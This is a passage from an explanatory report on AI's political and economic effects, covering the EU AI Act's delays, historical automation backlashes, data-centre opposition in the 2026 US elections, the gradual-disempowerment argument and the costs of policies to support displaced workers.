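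Courts and journals can't sort their work in the same way. Even if only 2% of lawsuits had merit, a judge would still owe everyone who sued a decision. Journals have a different problem, because an important paper may look unremarkable for years.

### Law-making at its own speed

Legislatures also have limited capacity, and AI keeps giving them new things to regulate. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices.

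On 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines, an amendment took effect that postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). The hiring rules will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows almost fivefold during their 16-month postponement. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about 20-fold.

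Part of the delay came from the same kind of bottleneck as in the other cases. Companies needed detailed technical standards to show that they complied, and the standards bodies hadn't finished writing them. Regulators in each country also had to prepare to enforce the rules. But postponement was also a political choice that many companies had lobbied for, so the EU can move faster than the delay suggests.

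The amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law. It also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers can evidently act within about a year when they agree on a narrow rule that needs little new administration. Broad rules for AI in hiring or medicine first need standards, inspectors and guidance, which take years to put in place however fast AI advances. The Commission can add some new uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but this saves time only if the duties for listed uses still suit the AI that companies are using by then.

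## Political reactions to automation and job loss

Lawmakers move faster when voters are angry, and losing work can make people angry for several reasons. Suppose the largest accountancy firm in a small town starts using AI and lets half its bookkeepers go. One may want better unemployment benefits because she has less money. She may also resent that a skill her neighbours respected now counts for little, which benefits don't fix. The café next door loses customers, so people who were never bookkeepers notice that the town is doing worse. A bookkeeper in the next town still has his job but votes differently because he expects to lose it. All of them may be angry at the people who got rich from the AI.

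The reason for the anger affects which party gains from it. Automation has more often gone together with support for anti-establishment parties of the right, even where governments paid displaced workers benefits. Lost income alone doesn't explain this, because it should mostly turn displaced workers towards left-wing parties that promise to redistribute money. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) looked for an explanation in what people get from work besides pay, using a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India.

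Twenty-six percent of workers valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. The rest mainly valued purpose, company or recognition, and the split was similar for rich and poor workers. A fifth would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary instead. Workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects overall. But among workers who expected AI to do real harm in their own industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply in those who valued their job for other reasons.

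That fits the idea that losing status makes people distrustful, which money alone may not fix. But distrustful people may expect the worst from AI, so this isn't proof. Jacobs also works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

### Threshing machines, robots and Chinese imports

The Captain Swing riots are one of the clearest cases of machines causing unrest. Between 1830 and 1832, English farm workers and craftsmen set fires, attacked officials and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income before machines took it over. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with the machines and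 13.6% of those without.

Farmers might have bought machines mainly in places already prone to unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Before the machines spread, parishes on clay had about as much unrest as the others. In 1830, parishes on lighter soil had both more machines and more riots, which is hard to explain unless the machines helped cause the riots.

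The size of the effect of threshing machines on riots is much less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.5 more riots for each extra machine, while a simple comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4. One reason for the gap is that the advertisements used to count machines missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. A poor harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed to the unrest.

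In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, probably because labourers there could leave for a factory job.

People in Western Europe reacted to industrial robots by voting differently rather than by rioting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated each person's exposure to robots from their region's mix of jobs before robots spread, how easily each occupation could be automated, and how fast their country was installing robots. They then compared people at the 75th percentile of exposure with people at the 25th.

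The more exposed group was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than the less exposed group, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' own institution. Average support for these parties was only about 5%. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied most, the gap reached 6.5 points. The gap remained after Anelli and colleagues accounted for the usual rival explanations, hostility to immigration and people's sense that their status was under threat.

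Competition from Chinese imports cost many American factory towns their main employers. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared areas whose industries faced a lot of new Chinese competition with areas that faced little. Between 2002 and 2016, a heavily exposed district became 13.2 percentage points more likely than a lightly exposed one to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. If the competition had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up by chance almost one time in ten, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

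The same economic shock pushed different groups of voters in opposite political directions, so job losses may not always help the same party. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, greater exposure to the shock raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points.

Small shifts in votes can still decide elections. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about 0.9 points more in counties heavily exposed to Chinese imports than in lightly exposed ones. Autor and colleagues calculate that if the growth in Chinese imports had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes nothing else about the campaign would have changed.

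### AI threatens different voters

The people who lost out in these three cases were farm labourers and factory workers. AI reaches better-paid, educated and urban workers first. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, because people in the exposed occupations are concentrated in Democratic-voting areas. A laid-off analyst in Boston may react differently from a laid-off furniture maker in North Carolina, and the historical studies don't show how.

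The few studies of AI itself have conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports more radical-right support among workers in exposed occupations in 26 European countries. But it uses surveys from before ChatGPT and measures exposure by matching patents to the tasks in each occupation. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption raised the Democratic share of the US presidential vote between 2020 and 2024, because it created jobs, improved local economies and attracted educated workers. Their measure is based on demand for AI workers, so it mainly captures places that were gaining from AI. Neither study covers a place where AI had displaced large numbers of people.

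Fear of job loss may affect politics before the losses happen. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that anxiety about losing work usually drives politics more than actual losses do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no clear difference until 2025 between Republicans and Democrats in how likely they thought AI was to displace them, but a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026.

The workers most exposed to AI aren't always the most worried about it. In an Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, which Semafor reported in August 2026, 40% of American workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their job better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, even though AI can do more of the higher earners' work. Higher earners may be more optimistic because they have savings and degrees and expect to cope with change, or because they use AI more and like it.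 If the first explanation is right, their optimism could disappear quickly once people like them started losing jobs.

Voters who worry about automation also need a party that offers a response to it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied about 1.5 million speeches given between 2023 and 2026 in 33 national parliaments, in wealthy and middle-income countries. Speeches about AI and work were still under 1% of the total in 2026. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were about encouraging AI and investing in it, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% were about training, and only 2.3% were about compensating people who lose out.

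Radical-right parties mostly supported adoption, as the mainstream right did, although workers threatened by automation are more likely than others to vote for them. The radical left called for restrictions most consistently. If AI started to displace many office workers, some party would probably change its position to win their votes, but it is hard to predict which.

### Unions

Unions have fought automation with mixed success. Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, and their new contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, partly over automation, and won a contract that limits it until 2030. Indian bank unions also resisted computers for years, and a 1983 agreement limited how many machines banks could install.

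These workers had leverage because their employers couldn't easily replace them. Automation can reduce that leverage. In a separate study of 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli and his co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. The regions lost members because jobs moved to industries where fewer people belong to a union. Unions didn't clearly shrink within the exposed industries. AI might reduce union membership less, since most of the American office workers whose jobs it threatens don't belong to a union, but that also means they have no union to call a strike.

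### Data centres and the 2026 US elections

Americans were already pessimistic about AI by the November 2026 elections. Transformer reports that most American adults in Pew surveys expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In another Pew survey this year, about 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 31% expected it to do as much good as harm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring ‘large-scale job displacement’*. In July, hundreds of protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a small turnout given how unpopular the industry is.

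Many more people have voted against data centres. Few people can vote on whether their employer uses AI, but they can often vote on whether a company builds a data centre near their home. Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote.

In November 2025, Democrats defeated two Republican members of Georgia's utility commission amid anger over electricity bills and data centres. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that the local power company had raised monthly bills six times in two years and planned to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mainly for data centres.

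A year later, data centres were an issue across the country. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about them, almost all negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Democrats won control of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) calls data centre hot spots that Republicans had long governed. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had promised to temporarily halt data centre construction.

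Tech industry money didn't prevent defeats for the candidates it backed. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A new group linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. AI companies weren't all on the same side, since Anthropic had given at least $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules.

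It is hard to say how many votes AI changed. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports these figures, but also that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. But many opponents were Republicans who voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost to Hinojosa, had already said the state would stop issuing new permits.

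Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it went to press had strongly pro-AI records. To tell whether supporting AI cost them votes, we would need to compare them with Republicans who kept equally close seats. If the same share of those winners were strongly pro-AI, the figure would not be evidence that views on AI affected the results. Defeated incumbents mostly came from closely contested places, where a bad year for their party would have hurt them whatever their views on AI.

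The local referendums are better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. Voters approved 44 of 47 measures to restrict them, with 77% of about 266,000 votes in favour, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by a campaigning news outlet. Ohio accounted for 21 of the successful measures, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Some were bans, while others only required extra approval or changed zoning rules. The votes took place mostly where people already had a reason to object, so the 77% can't represent the whole country, but it is close to the results of national polls that ask about a data centre nearby.

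Voters can oppose data centres without fearing for their jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. But when Gallup asked Americans about data centres this year, 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns, according to Slade and colleagues. Someone who worries about noise, water and electricity bills might object just as much to an aluminium smelter. The elections therefore show that AI companies have become politically vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence that voters have begun to punish those companies for job losses.

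This opposition could slow AI. International Business Times reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoria that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Epoch AI's researchers already expected electricity to be the first limit to take effect, and local bans would tighten it. Companies could build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but moving takes time. A long national moratorium could cause a plateau. Trump supports data centres and can veto new federal laws, so state and local limits are more likely for now.

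### Fast and slow displacement

If AI eventually forces 20% of workers into different work, as in the earlier example, a town with 10,000 workers would lose 100 jobs a year over 20 years, or 500 a year over four. About 90 people in a town that size become unemployed in an ordinary month, or 1,080 a year. Spread over 20 years, the change would raise that number by about 9%, which few people would notice. Over four years, it would raise it by nearly half, and almost everyone in the town would know somebody affected.

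Caprettini and Voth think the speed and concentration of job losses explain why threshing machines led to riots and later technologies mostly didn't. The machines removed most of the winter earnings of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Telephone operators and secretaries were a much smaller part of the workforce and lost their jobs more gradually. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one wave of riots among people who mostly couldn't vote. Predicting that fast AI displacement would cause riots in the 2030s is reasoning by analogy, and people who can vote the government out have less reason to riot.

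There is better evidence that slow displacement can also change politics. Robots spread through European factories over decades, and Anelli and colleagues still found a clear effect on votes. The Chinese import boom had largely ended by 2010, but the areas it hit hardest were still leaning Republican in 2016. Financial crises, by contrast, polarise Congress only temporarily, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite, perhaps because people tend to recover from them, while many displaced factory workers never recovered. If so, a four-year transition after which people found good jobs might leave less lasting anger than a 20-year decline.

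Slow displacement also leaves people with no one obvious to blame. When a steelworks closes, its workers lose their jobs at once and can protest together. If employers instead stop hiring junior staff, thousands of graduates fail to find a first job, and each may blame themselves. Parties might be slow to notice, since young people vote less than older people. Politicians could also persuade these graduates that immigrants or foreign competitors are to blame, because no single event links the missing jobs to AI.

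If the job losses took four years, they would fit within one US presidential term, and voters would probably blame whoever held office. A new president would have a strong mandate to act but little time to design policies. If the losses were spread over 20 years, there would be ten elections to Congress and plenty of time to test policies, but there might be too few displaced workers at each election to get those policies funded.

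The 2026 reaction fits neither pattern, because it came before any clear job losses from AI. Unemployment was about 4% when voters approved the data centre measures, and whether AI had displaced anyone was still in dispute. This gives Leicht's point about anxiety some direct support from the case of AI, though bills and noise explain part of the vote. Political pressure may follow news about what AI can do more closely than it follows job losses. If so, continued exponential progress would bring pressure for restrictions years before most displacement.

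### If governments no longer need people's work

Voters can only do something about AI if governments have to listen to them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments could stop having to listen without anyone planning it. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. A government needs workers to pay taxes, clerks to run its offices and soldiers to obey its orders. If it treats them badly enough, it risks tax evasion, strikes and mutiny.

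As AI takes over the work, governments depend less on workers and have less reason to keep people content. Laws and elections would still exist, but economic and political changes could reinforce each other. A company that earned its money from AI could spend it on lobbying for rules that favor AI and on media that make those rules popular. The new rules would then raise its income further. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would gradually lose influence until they could no longer get it back, even if no AI system ever openly turned against them. Amodei makes the same argument briefly when he says that democracy rests on ordinary people having economic leverage.

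Countries that depend on oil provide a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their governments already have an income that depends on few of their citizens. Kuwait's government gets around nine-tenths of its revenue from oil. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes. This roughly fits the argument.

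Rulers of these states still spend heavily on their citizens. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. The government feared its citizens' anger even though it didn't need their taxes. Saudi citizens became more comfortable without gaining a vote on how the country was run, and a rich country in which AI did most of the work could end up the same way.

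But Norway has been a stable democracy throughout its oil boom. It had strong parties, courts and unions before it found oil in 1969. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that becoming more dependent on oil generally didn't make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had mainly harmed democracy since the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI, and a private company in California earning most of it would be a different problem from a ruler doing so.

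The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. A ruler with oil money still needs loyal police officers and soldiers, who may have relatives among the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about automation also applies to those jobs. No country has ever had a security force that didn't depend on people, so there is neither evidence nor a close analogy for what would happen if one did.

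Another objection is that people don't have to work to vote. Most pensioners in rich countries don't work, yet they are among the most powerful voters. American politicians rarely dare to cut Social Security, the public pension. Even if only 55% of adults were in the labour force in 2050, as economists expect under rapid AI progress, the other 45% would keep their votes.

Pensioners are an imperfect comparison for a population in which hardly anyone works, because workers support pensions partly in the hope of getting one. A population without work would have no such allies, and would depend on the owners of AI and on officials who respected election results. In the 2026 elections, voters defeated a party whose donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but most of those voters had jobs and paid taxes, so the result doesn't show what would happen if most voters didn't.

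Doing necessary work hasn't always given people power. England depended on its farm labourers in 1830, yet the army put down their riots and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The riots helped bring about the political reforms of 1832, which gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In Qatar, foreigners do nearly all the work and have no vote, while the citizens who could live without working have more influence. Work is therefore only one source of political power, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker where people have others, such as secure voting rights, independent courts or a legal claim on the country's income.

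The argument also depends on how far workers' share of income falls. In the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, workers still get 45% of US income in 2050, so the government would still need their taxes. A state would begin to resemble Kuwait only in more extreme cases, such as the earlier example in which workers' share fell below 4% after 20 years. In that case, people would have the most bargaining power at the start. Norway acted early with its oil money, passing the law that set up its oil fund in 1990, six years before the first deposit.

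## Policies for the adjustment and what they would cost

Some displaced workers will need help getting another job, and others may need an income without one. A laid-off bookkeeper who could learn hospital billing needs training and money to live on while she trains. If no employer will hire her at a wage she can live on, training won't help, and the government would have to pay her or employ her. Neither policy stops income from shifting from wages to profits, which governments could address by taxing capital or owning some of it. They could also try to keep the bookkeeper in her old job by making people cheaper to employ or slowing the use of AI.

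### Help for people who can move

In 1962, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered free training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that at first, for more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress later expanded the programme, cut it, expanded it again and let it lapse in 2022.

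Researchers disagree about whether the training worked. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but that society lost about $53,800 per participant because of the time they spent out of work. The economist Benjamin Hyman later found much larger benefits with a better comparison. Some officials judged applications more strictly than others, so he could compare similar workers who were accepted or rejected by luck. Those accepted earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. Hyman's result probably deserves more weight, because the 2012 study stopped after four years and covered the Great Recession. But the gains he found faded in states where training was short.

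Wage insurance has stronger evidence. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training, take a worse-paid job, and receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the corresponding difference among workers whose applications officials had refused.

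Over four years, eligible workers spent nearly four months (1.26 quarters) less without work. They earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, while workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average. The government got back more in taxes and saved benefits than it paid out. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower pay on re-employment, although critics had feared that the subsidy would push people into bad jobs. The effect on employment had disappeared after four years, because by then the ineligible workers had found work too.

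### From one factory to the whole economy

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people it was meant for. Competition from China eliminated up to 2 million American jobs, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, about 22 million people leave office work in three and a half years. That is over 6 million a year, more than 120 times the number who started training under the programme.

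Finding teachers, and employers with vacancies at the end of the course, would be much harder than funding the programme. The Century Foundation, a think tank, puts the programme's training costs at $13,623 per participant, so training 6.3 million people a year would cost about $86 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. The training that works best prepares people for jobs that local employers are struggling to fill, and it usually screens applicants first. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports large and lasting gains from such programmes, but those that screen applicants can't take everyone.

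Helping one person into a job can keep another out of it. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in a French experiment, published in 2013, that gave young graduates help with their job search. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of graduates who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Encouragingly, Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance worked about as well in areas with high unemployment as elsewhere, but they warn that their cost estimate might not hold if the programme covered a much larger share of displaced workers.

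The old rules would also fit office workers badly. Wage insurance went only to people whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, so an accountant who went from $90,000 to $55,000 would have received nothing. Applicants also had to show that imports had cost them their job, and an equivalent test for AI would often be impossible to meet. If an accountancy firm lays people off because it lost clients to a cheaper rival that uses AI, it isn't clear whether AI displaced them. Leibenluft therefore suggests helping all displaced workers, with extra support for particular shocks. He also points out that it would be odd to give a well-paid lawyer who lost her job to AI more help than a cleaner who lost his for another reason.

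Unemployment insurance already covers workers whatever the cause of their layoff. It usually replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which is too short if displaced workers need eight or nine months to find work. People search harder when their benefits are about to run out, so longer benefits delay that effort. But in a slump with few vacancies, harder searching mostly changes who gets each job, which is why research cited by Dynan and colleagues favours more generous benefits when jobs are scarce.

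### Sharing the work that is left

European governments often pay firms to cut hours instead of staff. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, the state replaces much of the pay workers lose when their hours are cut. In April 2020 the scheme covered nearly 6 million workers. German unemployment rose by little more than a percentage point that year, while the US rate briefly reached almost 15%.

The pandemic was temporary, and most of those workers went back to full hours. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme during the much longer slump after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that used it cut hours sharply and kept many more people on the payroll. But weak firms were the most likely to use it, and as the slump went on, the subsidy kept people in jobs that weren't going to recover and slowed hiring at healthier firms nearby. If AI takes over claims handling for good, paying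 an insurer to keep its clerks would have the same problem. Short-time work could still give workers time to train.

In the extreme scenario, employment in office jobs falls by 21.5%. A permanently shorter week could in theory let all office workers keep their jobs, by cutting their hours from 40 to about 31. Their pay would fall too unless somebody topped it up, and the people who still have work to share may not do the same kind of job as those who lost theirs. Dynan and colleagues also consider lowering the retirement age, which would reverse decades of American policy.

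### Public jobs and basic income

The government could create public jobs, as it did in the Depression, when the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million Americans out of a labour force of about 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million people. The extreme scenario adds roughly 14 million to the unemployed. If each job paid $15 an hour and cost about $40,000 a year with benefits, employing all 14 million would cost $560 billion a year, or 1.7% of GDP. Building roads now needs skilled workers and expensive machines, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people. The need for care is growing, and many families can't afford it.

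A basic income is much more expensive because it goes to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for every person, including children, would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending other than defence and interest. If a basic income replaced existing benefits, it would shift money from disabled people and poor families with children to people who now receive little.

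In the extreme scenario, most people still have jobs, and electricians earn a third more than they would have without AI. Office workers are about 40% of adults, so most of the money spent on a basic income would go to other people. A bookkeeper who had earned $50,000 would get $12,000. Basic income would be less wasteful if nearly everyone lost their work.

Trials have mostly tested whether people stop working when they get free money. In a large recent American trial, partly funded by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people who received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 worked about six days a year more than others. The effect on work seems modest, but the participants knew that the payments would end, and nobody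 nearby paid higher taxes to fund them. If there weren't enough jobs, a government might not mind people working less.

Many people would rather have a job than a payment. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. In it, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult.

### A transfer of 9% of GDP

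Korinek and colleagues calculate the cost of compensating cognitive workers in their extreme scenario. If US GDP in 2030 would be 100 without AI, workers would get 60 of that, including about 38 for those in cognitive occupations. With AI, GDP is 132, but cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31%, or about 12. Replacing that 12 would take 9% of the larger GDP, roughly what the country spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still have about 94, compared with 62 without AI.

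That looks affordable because AI in this scenario is extremely productive. Korinek and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI replaces many workers but does the work only moderately better, no new tasks appear and companies are slow to add capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating the cognitive workers would take 84% of that gain. Moderately productive AI could therefore be harder for a government to deal with than extremely productive AI. The transfer would be smaller, but full compensation would leave little of the gain for anyone else.

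Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) that people worry too much about the labour share. Workers' total income also depends on how much GDP grows. If GDP per person would grow by 2% a year without AI and workers would get 60% of it, the share that leaves them no worse off after ten years is

60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10

where g is the growth rate with AI. At 5% growth, workers break even with 45% of GDP, and at 10% growth with only 28%. Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI:

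| View | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Share at which workers break even | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does little (after Acemoglu) | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates work (Tabarrok's own) | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | None |
| AI takes most work (after Amodei) | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | 5.3% of GDP |

The formula is right, but it treats workers as one group. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would be without AI, so by Tabarrok's measure workers need almost no support. But office workers need support worth 9% of GDP, because the gains of workers such as electricians don't go to accountants.

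In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) accepts that totals hide individual losses, but thinks the 9% figure makes adjustment look too hard. He gives three reasons. Accountants can retire while young people train as nurses instead, so nobody has to switch occupations. Governments can compensate workers by taxing wages less and consumption more. And governments have paid out large sums quickly before.

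The first reason depends on having time. If 2.5% of workers retire each year, retirement covers about 9% of office jobs in three and a half years, well short of the 21.5% that disappear. Over ten years it would cover 25%. Moving taxes from wages to consumption would help many people who still have jobs. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, and Tabarrok calculates that when workers get 45% of national income, each dollar of tax moved saves them 55 cents. But unemployed people pay no payroll tax and would pay the consumption tax, so they would be worse off unless they also received payments.

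His precedents are less reassuring than they look. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, but most of the extra help ended the next year. Britain paid out roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery, but the money went to the slaveowners, many of whom sat in Parliament or had friends there. The people they had enslaved got nothing. A government can find the money when the recipients have influence, but displaced workers may have less influence than they used to.

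### Who would pay

In the extreme scenario, owners of capital get about 55% of GDP. Raising 9% of GDP from them would take an extra tax of about 16 percentage points on all of that income. In practice it would take more, since some of the income only covers replacing worn-out machines. Dynan and colleagues assume that new capital income from AI would pay federal tax at about 15%, so the rate would have to roughly double, to about 30%. That is not far above the average of about 26% that the richest fifth of households already pay on their whole income.

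But without a rate increase, today's tax system would collect a smaller share of income as income shifted from wages to capital, because it taxes wages more heavily. Revenue could weaken while more people needed support. In the most disruptive of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, all the extra income from AI goes to capital, and growth lowers the federal debt by 49% of GDP over 30 years, compared with 94% if workers shared the extra income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that consumption taxes may also raise less when workers have less to spend.

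In Jackson and Kanik's model, whom to tax depends on how much AI companies compete. Competition keeps their profits down, and much of the gain goes to engineers and others who build AI, so compensation for displaced workers has to come from taxing those people's pay. A monopoly's profits grow too slowly at first to cover what displaced workers lose, so a tax on profits alone would fall short in the early years, when workers need it most, but would be enough later.

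Taxing AI use directly would raise little unless the rate were very high. One proposal would charge heavy AI users $50 for each megawatt-hour of electricity and send the money to households. If AI used 4% of US electricity in 2030, as economists expect, the tax would raise at most about $8 billion, or $31 per adult. Owners can also move capital abroad, which limits what any one country can collect unless others cooperate.

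A public wealth fund would give people a claim on profits without a yearly fight over tax rates. Governments can cut a tax with a narrow vote, and companies try to avoid paying it, but companies have an incentive to reward their shareholders. A large fund would take a long time to build. If the US government invested $320 billion a year, 1% of GDP, and earned 5% after inflation, it would have about $10.6 trillion after 20 years. Spending 3% of that each year would pay each adult about $1,200, similar to the dividend Alaska pays its residents from oil money. A fund that paid $12,000 would need over $100 trillion, more than three years of GDP.

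The best argument for starting a public fund early is that if AI makes companies far more valuable, a fund that already owns their shares would grow much faster. But the government would have to choose which companies to buy, and private AI companies may gain much of their value before the public can buy shares. In the mathematical model in *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI*, raising the public's share of AI profits from about 15% to 33% roughly halves how capable AI must be to pay for a basic income.

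### Who would agree, and profits earned abroad

Showing that the winners could compensate the losers doesn't ensure that they will. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" when they show only that compensation is possible. Trade Adjustment Assistance began as part of a bargain in which unions accepted lower tariffs. Once tariffs fell, politicians had little reason to keep their side of it, and by the 1970s unions called the programme "burial insurance". The US tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 also moved money away from the people a compensation scheme would help.

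Politicians may have an electoral reason to pay for assistance, though. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs, and that the effect was larger where officials had refused more applications for assistance. This evidence covers only trade and one election, but it suggests that promising help does little good if most applicants don't get it.

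These sums are all for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies pay their taxes. Suppose a bank in Manila replaces a clerk who earns $6,000 a year with an AI service from California that costs $3,000. The bank saves $3,000, which the Philippine government can tax. The other $3,000 leaves the country, and any profit on it goes mainly to American shareholders. The Philippines now charges 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services, which might bring in $360. If the clerk worked in a call centre for an American bank, the saving would go to America too, and the Philippines would lose the wage and gain almost nothing to tax. Tabarrok's larger economy would then be in another country, so compensation would need aid or an international tax agreement, and voters in rich countries have rarely supported much of either.

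### Keeping people in their jobs

American taxes make machines cheaper relative to workers. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that new equipment will face an effective federal tax of around 6%, while eliminating payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. If a worker costs $100 a day and an AI costs $90, that cut would make the worker cheaper, at about $85. But if AI's cost fell at the rate computing has been improving, about 30% more per dollar each year, AI would make up the difference in less than three months.

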